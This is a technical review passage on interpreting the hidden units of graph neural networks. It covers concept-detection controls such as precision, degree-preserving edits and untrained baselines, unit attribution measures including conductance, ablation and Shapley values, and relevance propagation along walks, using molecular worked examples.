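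How the new graphs differ from the old ones also matters. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied SynFlowNet, a graph network that builds molecules through known chemical reactions. They trained linear probes, which are linear models that predict a property from the network's hidden activations. They tested the probes on a random split of the molecules, then on a split in which training and test molecules shared no scaffold (the ring systems and the links between them). The probes' scores hardly changed, falling by at most 0.057. They also tested a baseline that predicted the properties from fingerprints and simple counts, without the network. For drug-likeness, the baseline scored higher than the probes on the random split, but its score fell from 0.612 to 0.568 on the scaffold split, where the probes scored higher.

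Testing on held-out graphs cannot expose a proxy that goes with the motif throughout the dataset. The BA2 rule for houses from the previous section contains only a triangle, yet it works as well on new BA2 graphs as on old ones because the triangles in both are parts of houses.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose a unit is active at 90% of a motif's nodes and at 5% of all other nodes, and the motif's nodes make up 2% of the total. Among 10,000 nodes, 200 belong to the motif and 9,800 do not. The unit is active at 180 of the first and 490 of the second, so

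precision = 180 / (180 + 490) = 27%

The unit is active at nine out of ten motif nodes, but almost three out of four of its activations are at nodes outside the motif. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could be active at no more than 20 of the 9,800 non-motif nodes, or 0.2%.

Some common measures, such as AUROC, do not reveal this problem. Treated as a yes-or-no classifier, the unit has an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925, whatever the share of motif nodes. Its intersection over union is only 180/690 = 0.26, so the score of Xuanyuan and colleagues, which uses this measure, does penalise false alarms. Pertl and colleagues keep a linear probe if its AUROC on held-out data is at least 0.60. A unit active at 25% of motif nodes and 5% of other nodes reaches that value, but if motif nodes are 2% of the total, its precision is only 9%.

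The opposite mistake is to check only the strongest activations. A S and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They compared the 30 molecules that most activated each feature with 30 that did not activate it. For one feature, 90% of the first group contained boron and none of the second did. The 90% is impressive because only 0.3% of all molecules contain boron, but that rarity also makes the 0% unsurprising, since 30 molecules picked at random would usually contain no boron either. The comparison also doesn't measure recall, so the feature could miss most of the 92 molecules with boron.

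### Edits that keep every degree

A more direct test is to destroy the motif, changing as little else as possible, and see whether the unit's activation disappears. One way is to replace two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. Every node then keeps its features and its degree (number of neighbours).

In chloronitrobenzene, we can replace one N–O bond and the C–Cl bond with N–Cl and C–O. The nitrogen still has three neighbours, but only one of them is an oxygen. Unit a from the first section drops from 1 to 0 (3 + 1 − 4), as a nitro detector should. A unit that only responds to nitrogens with three neighbours stays active and fails the test.

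The edited molecule is chemically odd, so a unit's activation could also change because the training data contained nothing like it. A fair comparison needs other swaps that leave the nitro group intact. If those change the activation just as much, losing the motif explains little of the drop.

For ring detectors, the test can be decisive. Swapping ends between one bond in each ring of biphenyl, at matching positions, can turn it into the carbon skeleton of heptalene. This removes both six-membered rings, but no activation changes in a standard network that doesn't use bond types. Swaps cannot remove every ring from a molecule that stays connected, because its numbers of atoms and bonds fix the number of independent rings. They can therefore test a claim about six-membered rings but not one about rings of any size, for which long chains are a better test.

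In a related experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues made pairs of molecules by deleting a functional group from each original and filling the gap with hydrogen. For the nitro group, a linear probe on a GCN's activations separated the originals from the edited versions with an AUROC of 0.99. The deletions also shifted the activations in similar directions across molecules, which suggests a consistent "nitro direction". But each deletion removes a nitrogen and two oxygens, so a direction that tracks the amount of oxygen could produce the same result. The swap in chloronitrobenzene rules out that explanation because it keeps all the atoms.

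### Planted motifs and look-alikes

Researchers can also build graphs in which they know where every motif is. These graphs need look-alikes that share the likely proxies but lack the motif. For a nitro detector, the look-alikes could be a nitrogen with one oxygen, a carbon with two oxygens, and a nitrogen with three carbons. For a ring detector, they should include long chains.

*Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2024) describes an experiment in which each graph consists of a random part with a house, a 3×3 grid, or both attached. The network has to recognise the graphs with both. A house contains one square and a grid four, so the number of squares is 1, 4 or 5. Linear probes on a GIN explain up to 93% of the variance in this number (R² = 0.93). Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues conclude that the networks use the number of squares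 to solve the task, and they call counting squares necessary for it.

The theorems above make it doubtful that the unit detects the motif, because a GIN cannot count squares in general. A simpler quantity also solves the task. If the random part is a tree and each shape is attached to it by one edge, the number of edges minus the number of nodes is 1 with a house, 3 with a grid and 5 with both. This difference can be computed from the nodes' degrees alone. If half of the graphs contain both shapes and the rest are split evenly between houses and grids, a linear fit on this difference predicts the number of squares with an R² of 0.93, the same as the best probe.

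Even a probe that recovered only the predicted class would reach an R² of 0.58, because every graph in the positive class has five squares. This helps explain why the networks' accuracy and their best probe scores had a correlation of 0.992.

None of this proves that the GIN uses edges minus nodes. It pools by mean, which preserves the average degree but not the size of the graph, so it would have to combine the information in some other way. The results at single nodes give reason to doubt that its units detect squares or triangles directly. In the GIN and in a GCN, probes predict a node's degree with an R² of 0.50 to 0.55, but its clustering coefficient, which depends on triangles, with an R² of only 0.05 to 0.17. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues say it is unclear why early layers contain information about some properties of the whole graph, and suggest that it may depend on the mix of graphs.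 Adding graphs with the same degrees but fewer squares would test this.

The cycle dataset of Pertl and colleagues allows a similar shortcut. Each planted ring joins the rest of the graph at one node, so its other nodes form a chain in which each node has exactly two neighbours. A unit could respond to the length of this chain without detecting that it closes into a ring.

### Untrained networks

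A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task. If a concept is as easy to find in its activations as in the trained network's, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that training produced a detector.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues made this comparison for ten substructures, including benzene, aniline and several types of ring. They trained networks to predict an energy property of molecules, then fitted linear probes to the trained networks and to untrained copies. The last four networks in the table are graph transformers, in which distant nodes can exchange information directly.

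| Network | Average AUROC, untrained | Average AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 |

In four of the six networks, the substructures were easier to read before training than after. The sum of the raw input features reached 0.844, higher than the trained GIN's score. Training clearly improved the results for properties of a molecule's three-dimensional shape, where the average R² rose from 0.186 to 0.610 in GRPE and from 0.083 to 0.589 in TokenGT. The control therefore separates information supplied by the architecture from information that comes with training.

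A S and colleagues found the same pattern in SynFlowNet. On 32,054 molecules, probes for eleven properties scored at most 0.036 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. For drug-likeness, the property the network was trained to optimise, the scores were 0.586 trained and 0.581 untrained. Their other controls had not revealed this. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, which rules out memorisation by the probe but doesn't show that the network learned the information in training. They used only one set of random weights, though a different set is unlikely to make such a small gap important. They did not run the untrained-network control for the sparse autoencoder's features, so the boron feature and similar ones for single halogens might also appear in an untrained network.

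Layer width can affect how untrained networks compare with trained ones. *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that untrained networks were competitive. With 128 hidden units per layer, this still held for GIN but less so for GraphConv, another message-passing design.

These experiments combine many units, so they do not show how well single units match concepts without training. An untrained layer could contain all the information needed to find nitro groups even if each of its units matches them poorly. A concept search keeps the best of many formulas for each unit, so even random units will get some high scores. The fair comparison for single units is therefore to run the same search on several untrained networks and compare their best scores with those of the trained network.

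Xuanyuan and colleagues report no tests with an untrained network, look-alikes or degree-preserving edits. Their shortest training run lasted one epoch, which is close to an untrained network but does not replace that control, because even one epoch can matter. In the GCN of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, functional groups became noticeably easier to read between epoch 0 and epoch 1, although an epoch on a dataset as small as MUTAG changes the weights much less.

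## How much does a unit contribute to a prediction?

For units in the last hidden layer, many graph networks allow an exact answer. The networks of Xuanyuan and colleagues pool each unit by sum and compute the class scores with a single layer of weights, so the score of class c is

y_c = β_c + Σ_k w_kc · n_k, where n_k = Σ_v h_k(v)

Here n_k is the pooled activation of unit k, w_kc is its readout weight for class c, and β_c is a constant. Unit k contributes w_kc · n_k to the score for class c, and the score is the sum of all units' contributions plus β_c.

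Each contribution also splits into one term per node, w_kc · h_k(v). Adding these terms over the units gives each node a score, and the scores form a heat map of the graph. This technique is called class activation mapping, and *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, adapted it from image networks. According to *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), it requires average pooling directly before the classifier, but sum pooling works equally well. The heat map doesn't show the units' separate terms, so it is the same for networks A and B from the second section.

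A large contribution doesn't have to matter for the prediction. If two units always have the same activation and their weights are 5 and −5, both contributions can be large, but they always cancel.

### Contributions that separate the classes

In a two-class network, a unit with a pooled activation of 4 and a weight of 3 for each class adds 12 to both scores. The difference between the scores stays the same, so the predicted probabilities do too. Xuanyuan and colleagues found units in their IMDB-Binary network that respond to nodes with many neighbours and have positive weights for both the action and romance classes.

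They therefore measure a unit's importance by how much its contributions differ between classes:

importance(k) = average over graphs of Var( w_k1·n_k, …, w_kr·n_k )

Here r is the number of classes. With two classes, contributions of p and q have a variance of ((p − q)/2)². The unit that adds 12 to both scores has a variance of 0, while a unit that adds 1 to one score and subtracts 1 from the other has a variance of 1. Because the variance squares differences, large graphs can dominate the average. If a unit is equally active at every atom, doubling the number of atoms in a molecule doubles n_k under sum pooling and quadruples the variance.

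Xuanyuan and colleagues also report a unit's "absolute contribution", which they define as its readout weight for the class. In MUTAG, it was typically much higher for carbon ring units than for others. But weights alone are hard to compare. If we make a unit's activations ten times larger and its readout weights ten times smaller, the product w_kc · n_k and every prediction stay the same, but the unit looks less important.

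Another of their measures, correctness, is the correlation between a unit's pooled activation and the network's loss, ignoring the sign. A unit that is most active when the network is wrong can therefore score as high as one that is most active when it is right. A unit can also score high even if the network doesn't use it. Unit c from the first section, a copy of unit a with a readout weight of 0, has the same correctness as a, but the variance measure gives c a value of 0.

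Finally, they adapt GNNExplainer to learn a mask over units instead of edges for a single prediction. The loss is again −log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of the class to explain. With two classes and a linear readout, P(c) rises whenever the mask lets through more of a unit that favours c over the other class. The best mask value is therefore 1 for every unit that favours c, however small its contribution, and 0 for every unit that favours the other class. GNNExplainer penalises the size of the mask, but the published loss for units does not. Mask values can differ among the units that favour c only because training stops before they reach 1.

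### Four measures for earlier layers

A unit in an earlier layer affects the score through later, nonlinear layers, and there are several reasonable ways to divide the score among such units. To compare them, we can compute unit a in two steps. Let the first layer have a unit p that is 1 at nitrogens and a unit q that is 1 at oxygens, both 0 elsewhere. Then

a(v) = ReLU( 3·p(v) + sum of q over v's neighbours − 4 )

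For nitrobenzene, the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. If either p or q is missing, it is 0.

**Gradient times activation** multiplies a unit's activation at each node by the gradient of the score with respect to it, and adds up the results:

Σ_v h_k(v) · ∂y/∂h_k(v)

This assumes that the score would keep changing at its current rate if the activation fell to 0. In the example, p gets 1 × 3 = 3 and q gets 2 × 1 = 2. These add up to 5, but the score is 1. The difference comes from the constant −4. If the later layers consist only of weights, sums and ReLUs, with no constants, the values add up to the score. In MINAR, He and colleagues use a similar first-order approximation to estimate the effect of removing a connection.

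**Conductance** avoids relying on the gradient at one point. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derive it from integrated gradients by keeping only the part of each gradient that passes through the unit:

Cond_k = Σ_i (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ Σ_v ∂y/∂h_k(v) · ∂h_k(v)/∂xᵢ dα

The index i runs over all input features of all nodes, and the baseline x′ and the path are the same as for integrated gradients. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that we can compute the same number more simply by moving the input from the baseline to x in small steps, multiplying the change in the unit's activation at each step by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, and adding up the products. With a baseline of zero, p gets 0.6 and q gets 0.4.

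**Ablation** of either p or q, with a reference value of 0, lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each therefore gets a contribution of 1, for a total of 2.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a group's reward among its members. Here the members are units, and V(S) is the network's output when only the units in the set S are intact. For a layer of m units,

φ_k = (1/m) · Σ_S [ V(S with k) − V(S) ] / C(m − 1, |S|)

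The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain k, and C(m − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. We get the same value if we restore the units one at a time, record how much the output rises when we restore k, and average over all orders. In the example, the score rises only when we restore the second unit. Each unit is second in half of the orders, so p and q each get 1/2.

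The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all units and the output with none. The conductances of a layer add up to y(x) − y(x′) if the input affects the score only through that layer. This condition fails in Xu and colleagues' version of GIN, where the readout receives every layer directly. The scores from ablation and from gradient times activation don't necessarily add up to either difference.

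For last-layer units with a linear readout, all four measures give w_kc · n_k, as long as the reference value is 0 and the unit is inactive on the baseline input.

### Four copies of one unit

Now suppose the last layer contains four copies of unit a and the readout caps their sum at 1:

y = min( n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄, 1 )

For nitrobenzene, each copy has a pooled activation of 1, so any one of them is enough for the full score. Removing one leaves a sum of 3 and the score stays at 1, so ablation gives each copy 0, although removing all four would lower the score to 0. Shapley values give each copy 1/4. The first copy restored raises the score from 0 to 1, the others add nothing, and each copy is first in a quarter of the orders.

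The table compares this case with the previous one. The score to divide is 1 in both.

| Measure | p | q | Total | Each of four copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

Ablation counts the score twice when two units are both necessary and misses it when units can replace each other. Conductance and Shapley values add up to 1 in both cases, but the two methods differ on p and q. Conductance is higher for p than for q because p has the larger weight, whereas Shapley values depend only on the outcomes of removing units, which are the same for p and q.

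Xuanyuan and colleagues report, without giving figures, that ablation was a poor measure of importance in their networks because so many units were redundant. But their readout is linear, so removing one of several copies still lowers the class score by w_kc · n_k. Redundancy can hide a unit's contribution only if the experimenter measures the predicted class, the accuracy or the probability instead of the score. For example, if the difference between two class scores comes entirely from four copies that each add 2, the probability of the favoured class is 99.97% with all four copies, 99.75% with three and 88% with one.

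One remedy is to remove units in groups, but a layer of 64 units has about 18 billion billion subsets, too many to test each one. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, describes finding the responsible group by ablation as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied a related problem in language models. They replaced the outputs of two components, one at a time or together. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection between the components was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they replaced both. But for one pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the interaction was small. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of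 its typical size.

Shapley values have their own drawback when a unit has many copies. If ten copies share a contribution of 1, each gets 0.1, and a unit that contributes 0.3 alone ranks above all of them. A reader who looks only at the top of the list would miss the larger contribution. A Shapley value of 1/4 also doesn't predict the effect of removing that unit, since in the example above the prediction doesn't change until the last copy is removed.

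### Tests on other networks, and on graphs

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image network. For each of 100 images, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time. They also trained classifiers on a few filters chosen by each measure, using four sets of five image labels. Internal influence, an earlier measure, averages the gradient along the path from the baseline without multiplying it by the change in activation.

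| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation agreed best with ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. Conductance still found small groups of important filters, and removing an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough to change the predicted label. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images. But in a network that rates reviews, many filters influenced each prediction, which Dhamdhere and colleagues interpret as redundancy.

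Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of another image network, using its accuracy as V. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Computing exact values would require evaluating every subset of filters, so they sampled random orderings of the filters and concentrated on those that might belong in the top 100. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) computes the values within a single layer to decide which units to delete. Ghorbani and Zou object that working within one layer ignores interactions with units in other layers.

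No published study appears to have computed conductance or Shapley values for the individual hidden units of a graph network. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) computes a continuous version of Shapley values exactly, but for nodes. *DINE* (2023) scores individual dimensions of node embeddings, such as those made by DeepWalk, which is not a GNN. DINE removes one dimension and measures how much worse the embeddings predict an edge. Because this is ablation, two dimensions that carry the same information can both score near 0.

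Versions of gradient times activation are common on graphs, but researchers usually sum the unit terms into node scores. Grad-CAM, which Pope and colleagues also adapted, replaces the readout weight in class activation mapping with a gradient. *Explainable and Position-Aware Learning in Digital Pathology* (2023) applies Grad-CAM to graphs made from tissue images and notes that it works at any layer.

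In *Where Black-box Drug-Target Interaction Prediction Models Look*, Vefghi, Rahmati and Akbari (2026) come closest to a unit-level study. They examined BridgeDPI, a model whose graph has one node for a drug, one for a protein and 64 learned nodes that link them. At the output of the graph layers, they computed integrated gradients and four other attributions for the drug node's 128 activations and the protein node's 128. They then set each node's highest-ranked activations to zero.

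The size of a node's attributions did not predict whether removing its activations would raise or lower the predicted score. On a dataset of proteins from the worm *C. elegans*, all five methods gave larger average attributions to the drug node. Yet removing the drug node's activations raised the score, and removing the protein node's lowered it. The averages ignored signs, so they could not distinguish activations that raise the score from those that lower it. Because the study reports totals for each node, and both nodes have the same 128 units, these results compare the nodes but do not identify which units matter.

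The missing studies could be done with existing software and little computing time. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, computes the conductance of every unit in a chosen layer. Estimating Shapley values for a layer of 64 units from 1,000 random orders of the units takes about 64,000 runs of the network per graph, which is manageable for a small molecule. However, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the widely used GNN library PyTorch Geometric, covers only masks over nodes, edges and their features.

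### What to replace a unit with

All of these measures compare the actual prediction with an alternative, and the result depends on which alternative is used. Suppose a unit has a readout weight of 1 and a pooled activation of 11 on molecules with a nitro group and 10 on all others. Compared with an activation of 0, it contributes 11 to the score of a nitro compound. If half the molecules have a nitro group, the average activation is 10.5, and compared with that the unit contributes only 0.5. The 11 is how much the score would fall without the unit, and the 0.5 is how much more the unit adds for this molecule than it does on average.

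Ghorbani and Zou replace a filter's output with its average over many images, so that later layers still receive a signal of normal size. On graphs with sum pooling, replacing each node's activation with an average makes the pooled activation grow with the number of nodes. If unit a has an average activation of 0.05, putting this value at all twelve atoms of benzene gives a pooled activation of 0.6, although benzene has no nitro group. A molecule with 60 atoms would get 3. In the last layer, we can avoid this by replacing the pooled activation itself.

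Replacement values can also produce activations outside the range that occurred in training. Suppose a unit's activation h is between 5 and 7 at every node of every training graph, and a later unit computes ReLU(4 − h). The later unit is 0 on all of these graphs. Setting the first unit to 0 raises the later one to 4 at every node, so the score may change because of a unit that never affects normal predictions. Conductance can have the same problem, because its path passes through unrealistic inputs such as half a nitrogen atom.

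Scaling edges instead of node features causes further problems. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) explains that replacing messages with zeros changes how many neighbours a node appears to have. In networks with several layers, partly present edges also weaken the gradients that reach the lower layers, so integrated gradients underestimates information that travels along many edges.

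For motifs, the degree-preserving edits from the previous section provide a better reference. We can run the network on chloronitrobenzene and replace one unit's activations, atom by atom, with those from the edited version without the nitro group. The change in the score measures how much the unit's response to this edit affects the prediction. The unit produces each replacement activation on an actual input, the edited molecule, but the combination with the other units' activations may still be unusual.

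### Do units with clear meanings matter more?

On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, Xuanyuan and colleagues compared each unit's importance, measured by variance, with its concept score from the third section. The most important units typically had concept scores of about 0.5. The researchers suggest that these units are harder to summarise with rules, but they found no negative correlation between importance and concept score.

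The scores of the most important units are weak evidence for that suggestion, because most units scored near 0.5. If 60% of all units score between 0.4 and 0.6, the most important unit has a 60% chance of scoring in that range even if importance is unrelated to score. The result does rule out choosing units by concept score alone, because that would leave out many of the units that contribute most.

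Correctness, however, rose with the concept score on MUTAG and slightly on Reddit-Binary. A unit can have high correctness without affecting any prediction, as unit c illustrates, so this rise doesn't show that the network relies more on units with clear meanings.

In *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*, Walter, Webb and Gillet (2024) describe the hidden units of an ordinary neural network and measure how much each contributes to a prediction. The network predicts mutagenicity from a list of the fragments in a molecule. For each of its 512 hidden units, they find substructures shared by the compounds that activate it strongly. To explain a prediction, they measure each unit's importance with integrated gradients, assign it to the atoms that match the unit's substructures, and add up the results over all units. A unit that responds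 to nitro groups but has no influence on the prediction therefore adds nothing to the explanation.

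## How can information be traced from layer to layer?

Conductance, described in the previous section, gives each hidden unit a share of the score, but it does not show where the unit's information came from or which later units used it. We can trace the information by starting from the score and working backwards one layer at a time, dividing the amount at each unit among the units that feed it.

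### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, makes this division with a fixed rule. The amount at a unit is its relevance. In the last hidden layer, this is the unit's contribution to the score. A unit j in the layer before gets

R_j = Σ_k ( h_j·w_jk / Σ_i h_i·w_ik ) · R_k

Here h_j is the activation of unit j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to a later unit k, and i runs over all units that feed k. The fractions for each k add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the score. This is the conservation rule. In a graph network, each unit counts separately at every node, so the sums run over unit-node pairs.

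For nitrobenzene, we can use the two-step version of unit a from the previous section. At the nitrogen, unit p supplies 3, and unit q supplies 1 from each oxygen. Subtracting the constant 4 leaves an activation of 1, which is also the score. The rule leaves out the constant and divides by 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so p gets 0.6 and q gets 0.2 at each oxygen. Conductance gave the same totals for p and q. If the division included the constant, the three shares would be 3, 1 and 1, as with gradient times activation, and the constant would get −4.

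Users of LRP usually look only at the relevance of the inputs, although LRP also computes a relevance for every hidden unit. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (Schwarzenberg, Hübner et al., 2019) was an early attempt to display the hidden layers of a graph network. The network sorts sentences from medical abstracts into five types, such as "method" and "result". Each sentence is a graph whose nodes are words and whose edges are grammatical links between them. The network has two GCN layers followed by max pooling, and reached an F1 of 0.822.

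One visualization colours each word at each layer by the total relevance of its units, and draws each edge thicker the more relevance it carries between layers. In the sentence "A total of 116 patients were randomized", the word "patients" had about a fifth of the relevance at the input and after the first layer, but none after the second. By then, "116" had 41%, because the network had gathered information from "total" and "patients" there. Displaying only the input would not show this shift.

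To test the display, they deleted edges and measured the network's accuracy, which fell much faster when they started with the most relevant edges. The effect was small, though. The plotted F1 scores fell only from about 0.82 to about 0.78, even though the deletions continued until no edges were left, so this classifier depends mostly on the words themselves.

This method traces nodes, giving one number per word and one per edge in each layer, but it does not separate complete routes. If a node receives information from two neighbours and passes it on to two others, the display does not show how much each of the four routes through it carried.

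### Scoring walks

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score the routes themselves. A walk is a sequence of nodes v₀, v₁, …, v_L, with one node for the input and one for each of the L layers. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to a neighbour. Their method, GNN-LRP, applies the LRP rule repeatedly, each time keeping only the relevance that goes to the next node of the walk. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, write the result as a product:

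R(v₀, …, v_L) = Σ T(v₀k₀, v₁k₁) · … · T(v_L₋₁k_L₋₁, v_Lk_L) · r(v_Lk_L)

Each T is the fraction of the later unit's relevance that the LRP rule passes back to the earlier unit. The last factor, r, is the relevance of unit k_L at node v_L in the last layer. The sum runs over all choices of the units k₀, …, k_L.

To get walks with two steps, we can add a second layer to the example. Let a first-layer unit g be 1 at every carbon, and let a second-layer unit be

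d(v) = ReLU( g(v) + sum of a over v's neighbours − 1 )

In nitrobenzene, d is 1 at the carbon that holds the nitro group and 0 elsewhere. Its relevance of 1 splits equally between g at that carbon and a at the nitrogen. The 0.5 at the nitrogen then splits as before:

| Walk | Calculation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| O → N → C (for each oxygen) | 1/5 × 1/2 × 1 | 0.1 |
| N → N → C | 3/5 × 1/2 × 1 | 0.3 |
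| C → C → C | 1 × 1/2 × 1 | 0.5 |

The relevances of the walks add up to the score of 1, but we cannot use them to predict how the score changes if we remove part of the molecule. The walk that stays at the carbon has a relevance of 0.5 and uses no bond, yet cutting the N–C bond lowers the score to 0, because g alone does not exceed the threshold.

Schnake and colleagues justify using walks by pointing out that each layer multiplies activations by edge weights once. If the layers consist only of weights, sums and ReLUs, without constants, the score of a network with L layers is therefore a sum of products of L edge weights, at least near the given graph. Each product is the joint effect of a set of edges, which scores for single edges cannot express.

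One test of GNN-LRP added nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest, and another removed nodes in the order that should change it least. Both used seven networks trained on five tasks: an artificial one, sentiment, two molecular properties and image recognition. GNN-LRP did best on all seven networks when removing nodes and on six when adding them. The exception was on sentiment, where GNNExplainer did slightly better (20.23 against 20.05).

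Some of the walks also showed how the networks worked. SchNet, a graph network for molecules, receives atom types and distances but no bond types. The average relevance of a bond to the predicted energy still rose from single to higher-order bonds, in line with their strength. In an image network, the nodes were positions in the image. When the network classified a picture as "dumbbell", the walks in the third and fourth blocks of layers stayed on the dumbbell or on the arm holding it. In the fifth block, walks from both converged near the wrist, so the network had combined the dumbbell and the arm there.

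GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. Xiong and colleagues found that computing all walks took 16 seconds for a three-layer network on a graph of 25 nodes. They estimated that four layers and 1,000 nodes would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years. Their approximate search found the most relevant walk in 0.003 seconds in the first case and 0.137 seconds in the second.

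The larger graphs simulated the spread of a disease, and the network predicted who would be infected after four steps. The five highest-scoring walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time.

### Masks, gradients and paths

Walks also connect explanation methods that look quite different. He, Rafiey and colleagues, whose analysis of GNNExplainer is in the second section, give each edge a separate weight in every layer. Suppose information in a linear network crosses an edge in the first layer and returns across it in the second. If both layers share one weight ω, the score is ω². At ω = 1, the gradient is 2, but removing the edge lowers the score by only 1. With separate weights, the score is ω₁ω₂. When both weights are 1, each gradient is 1, and removing the edge from either layer lowers the score by 1.

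The same holds for any linear network with separate weights. An edge's gradient in a layer equals both the effect of removing the edge from that layer and the total of all walks that cross it there. In each layer, the edges' gradients add up to the score.

ReLUs break this equality, because removing an edge can switch a unit on or off. He, Rafiey and colleagues recover linear behaviour only on average, by assuming that every ReLU is active independently and with the same probability. Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Still, in their experiments, gradients and removal gave very similar results for every layer of a four-layer network.

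GNNExplainer's masks are harder to relate to gradients. They follow the sign of an edge's gradient if that sign stays the same for all edge weights between 0 and 1. In a one-layer linear network, the masks were almost identical to a list of the edges with positive gradients, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. In the four-layer network, the similarity was 0.85. Few gradients changed sign over this range on the node classification datasets, but almost all did on the graph classification datasets, which included MUTAG.

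He, Rafiey and colleagues also improved the search for walks. The approximate search of Xiong and colleagues averages over the units at each node before fixing the rest of the walk. The new search sums over units only at the end. On another simulated epidemic, it found 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for the older method, in about the same time. These percentages measure agreement with the simulation, not with an exhaustive list of the network's own walks.

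### What cancels inside a walk

GNN-LRP calculates the relevance of individual units at every step but sums these values before reporting a result, so it shows only which nodes the information passed through. Suppose an oxygen atom activates two units at the neighbouring nitrogen, s to 3 and t to 2, and the score is y = s − t = 1. The basic LRP rule gives s a relevance of 3/(3 − 2) = 3 and t a relevance of −2/(3 − 2) = −2. Both relevances go back entirely to the oxygen, so the walk O → N carries +3 through s and −2 through t. GNN-LRP reports only the sum, +1, without the contribution of either unit.

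It would give the same number if a single unit carried +1. But s and t each have a larger effect on the score than this. Setting s to 0 lowers the score from 1 to −2, and setting t to 0 raises it from 1 to 3. Schwarzenberg and colleagues' version of the rule counts only positive weights, so it would give s the full +1 and t nothing. Even showing each unit separately would then miss t.

Each unit's relevance also depends on the version of the rule. If s were 100 and t were 99, the basic rule would assign them +100 and −99 for a score of 1. To avoid such extremes, Schnake and colleagues replace each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w), which gives positive weights more influence. With γ = 3, the relevance of s in the original example falls from 3 to 12/10 = 1.2, and that of t changes from −2 to −2/10 = −0.2. The walk's relevance is still +1, but the units' values no longer match the effects of removing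 them. Xiong and colleagues mostly reduce γ from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last, so a walk's relevance combines both versions of the rule.

A unit-level trace needs a second index at each step, for the unit. Its relevance is a single term of the sum above:

R(v₀k₀, …, v_Lk_L) = T(v₀k₀, v₁k₁) · … · T(v_L₋₁k_L₋₁, v_Lk_L) · r(v_Lk_L)

This index creates a huge number of paths. A three-layer network has 476 walks over the 14 atoms of nitrobenzene. If every layer has 64 units and each atom has one nonzero input feature, each walk splits into 64³ unit-level walks, for a total of about 125 million. Xiong and colleagues report that the number grows as (M·N)ᴸ for M nodes, N units per layer, and L layers.

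Finding the strongest of these walks is much easier than listing them all. Because the relevance of a unit-level walk is a product, the best continuation from a given unit and node doesn't depend on the earlier steps. The search can therefore go through the layers once, storing one best continuation for each pair of unit and node. It maximises the absolute value because two negative fractions have a positive product. This method is exact for unit-level walks but not for node-level walks, whose relevances are sums of many products.

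Xiong and colleagues tested the search on BA-2motif, the artificial dataset of houses and rings called BA2 in an earlier section. The search found the 100 strongest unit-level walks in 3.4 seconds, while listing all walks took over three hours. In a graph of one class, all 100 walks went through unit 9 in the first layer and unit 11 in the second, and all raised the score. In a graph of the other class, 64 of the 100 used the same two units but lowered the score. The other 36 went from unit 9 to unit 5 and raised it.

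The walks with opposite signs show that units 11 and 5 have opposite effects on the same prediction, which node-level results would not reveal. These walks visit different nodes, so they don't show cancellation within one walk. Some cancellation could still be hidden, because each GIN layer contains a small multilayer network and the listed walks skip the units inside it.

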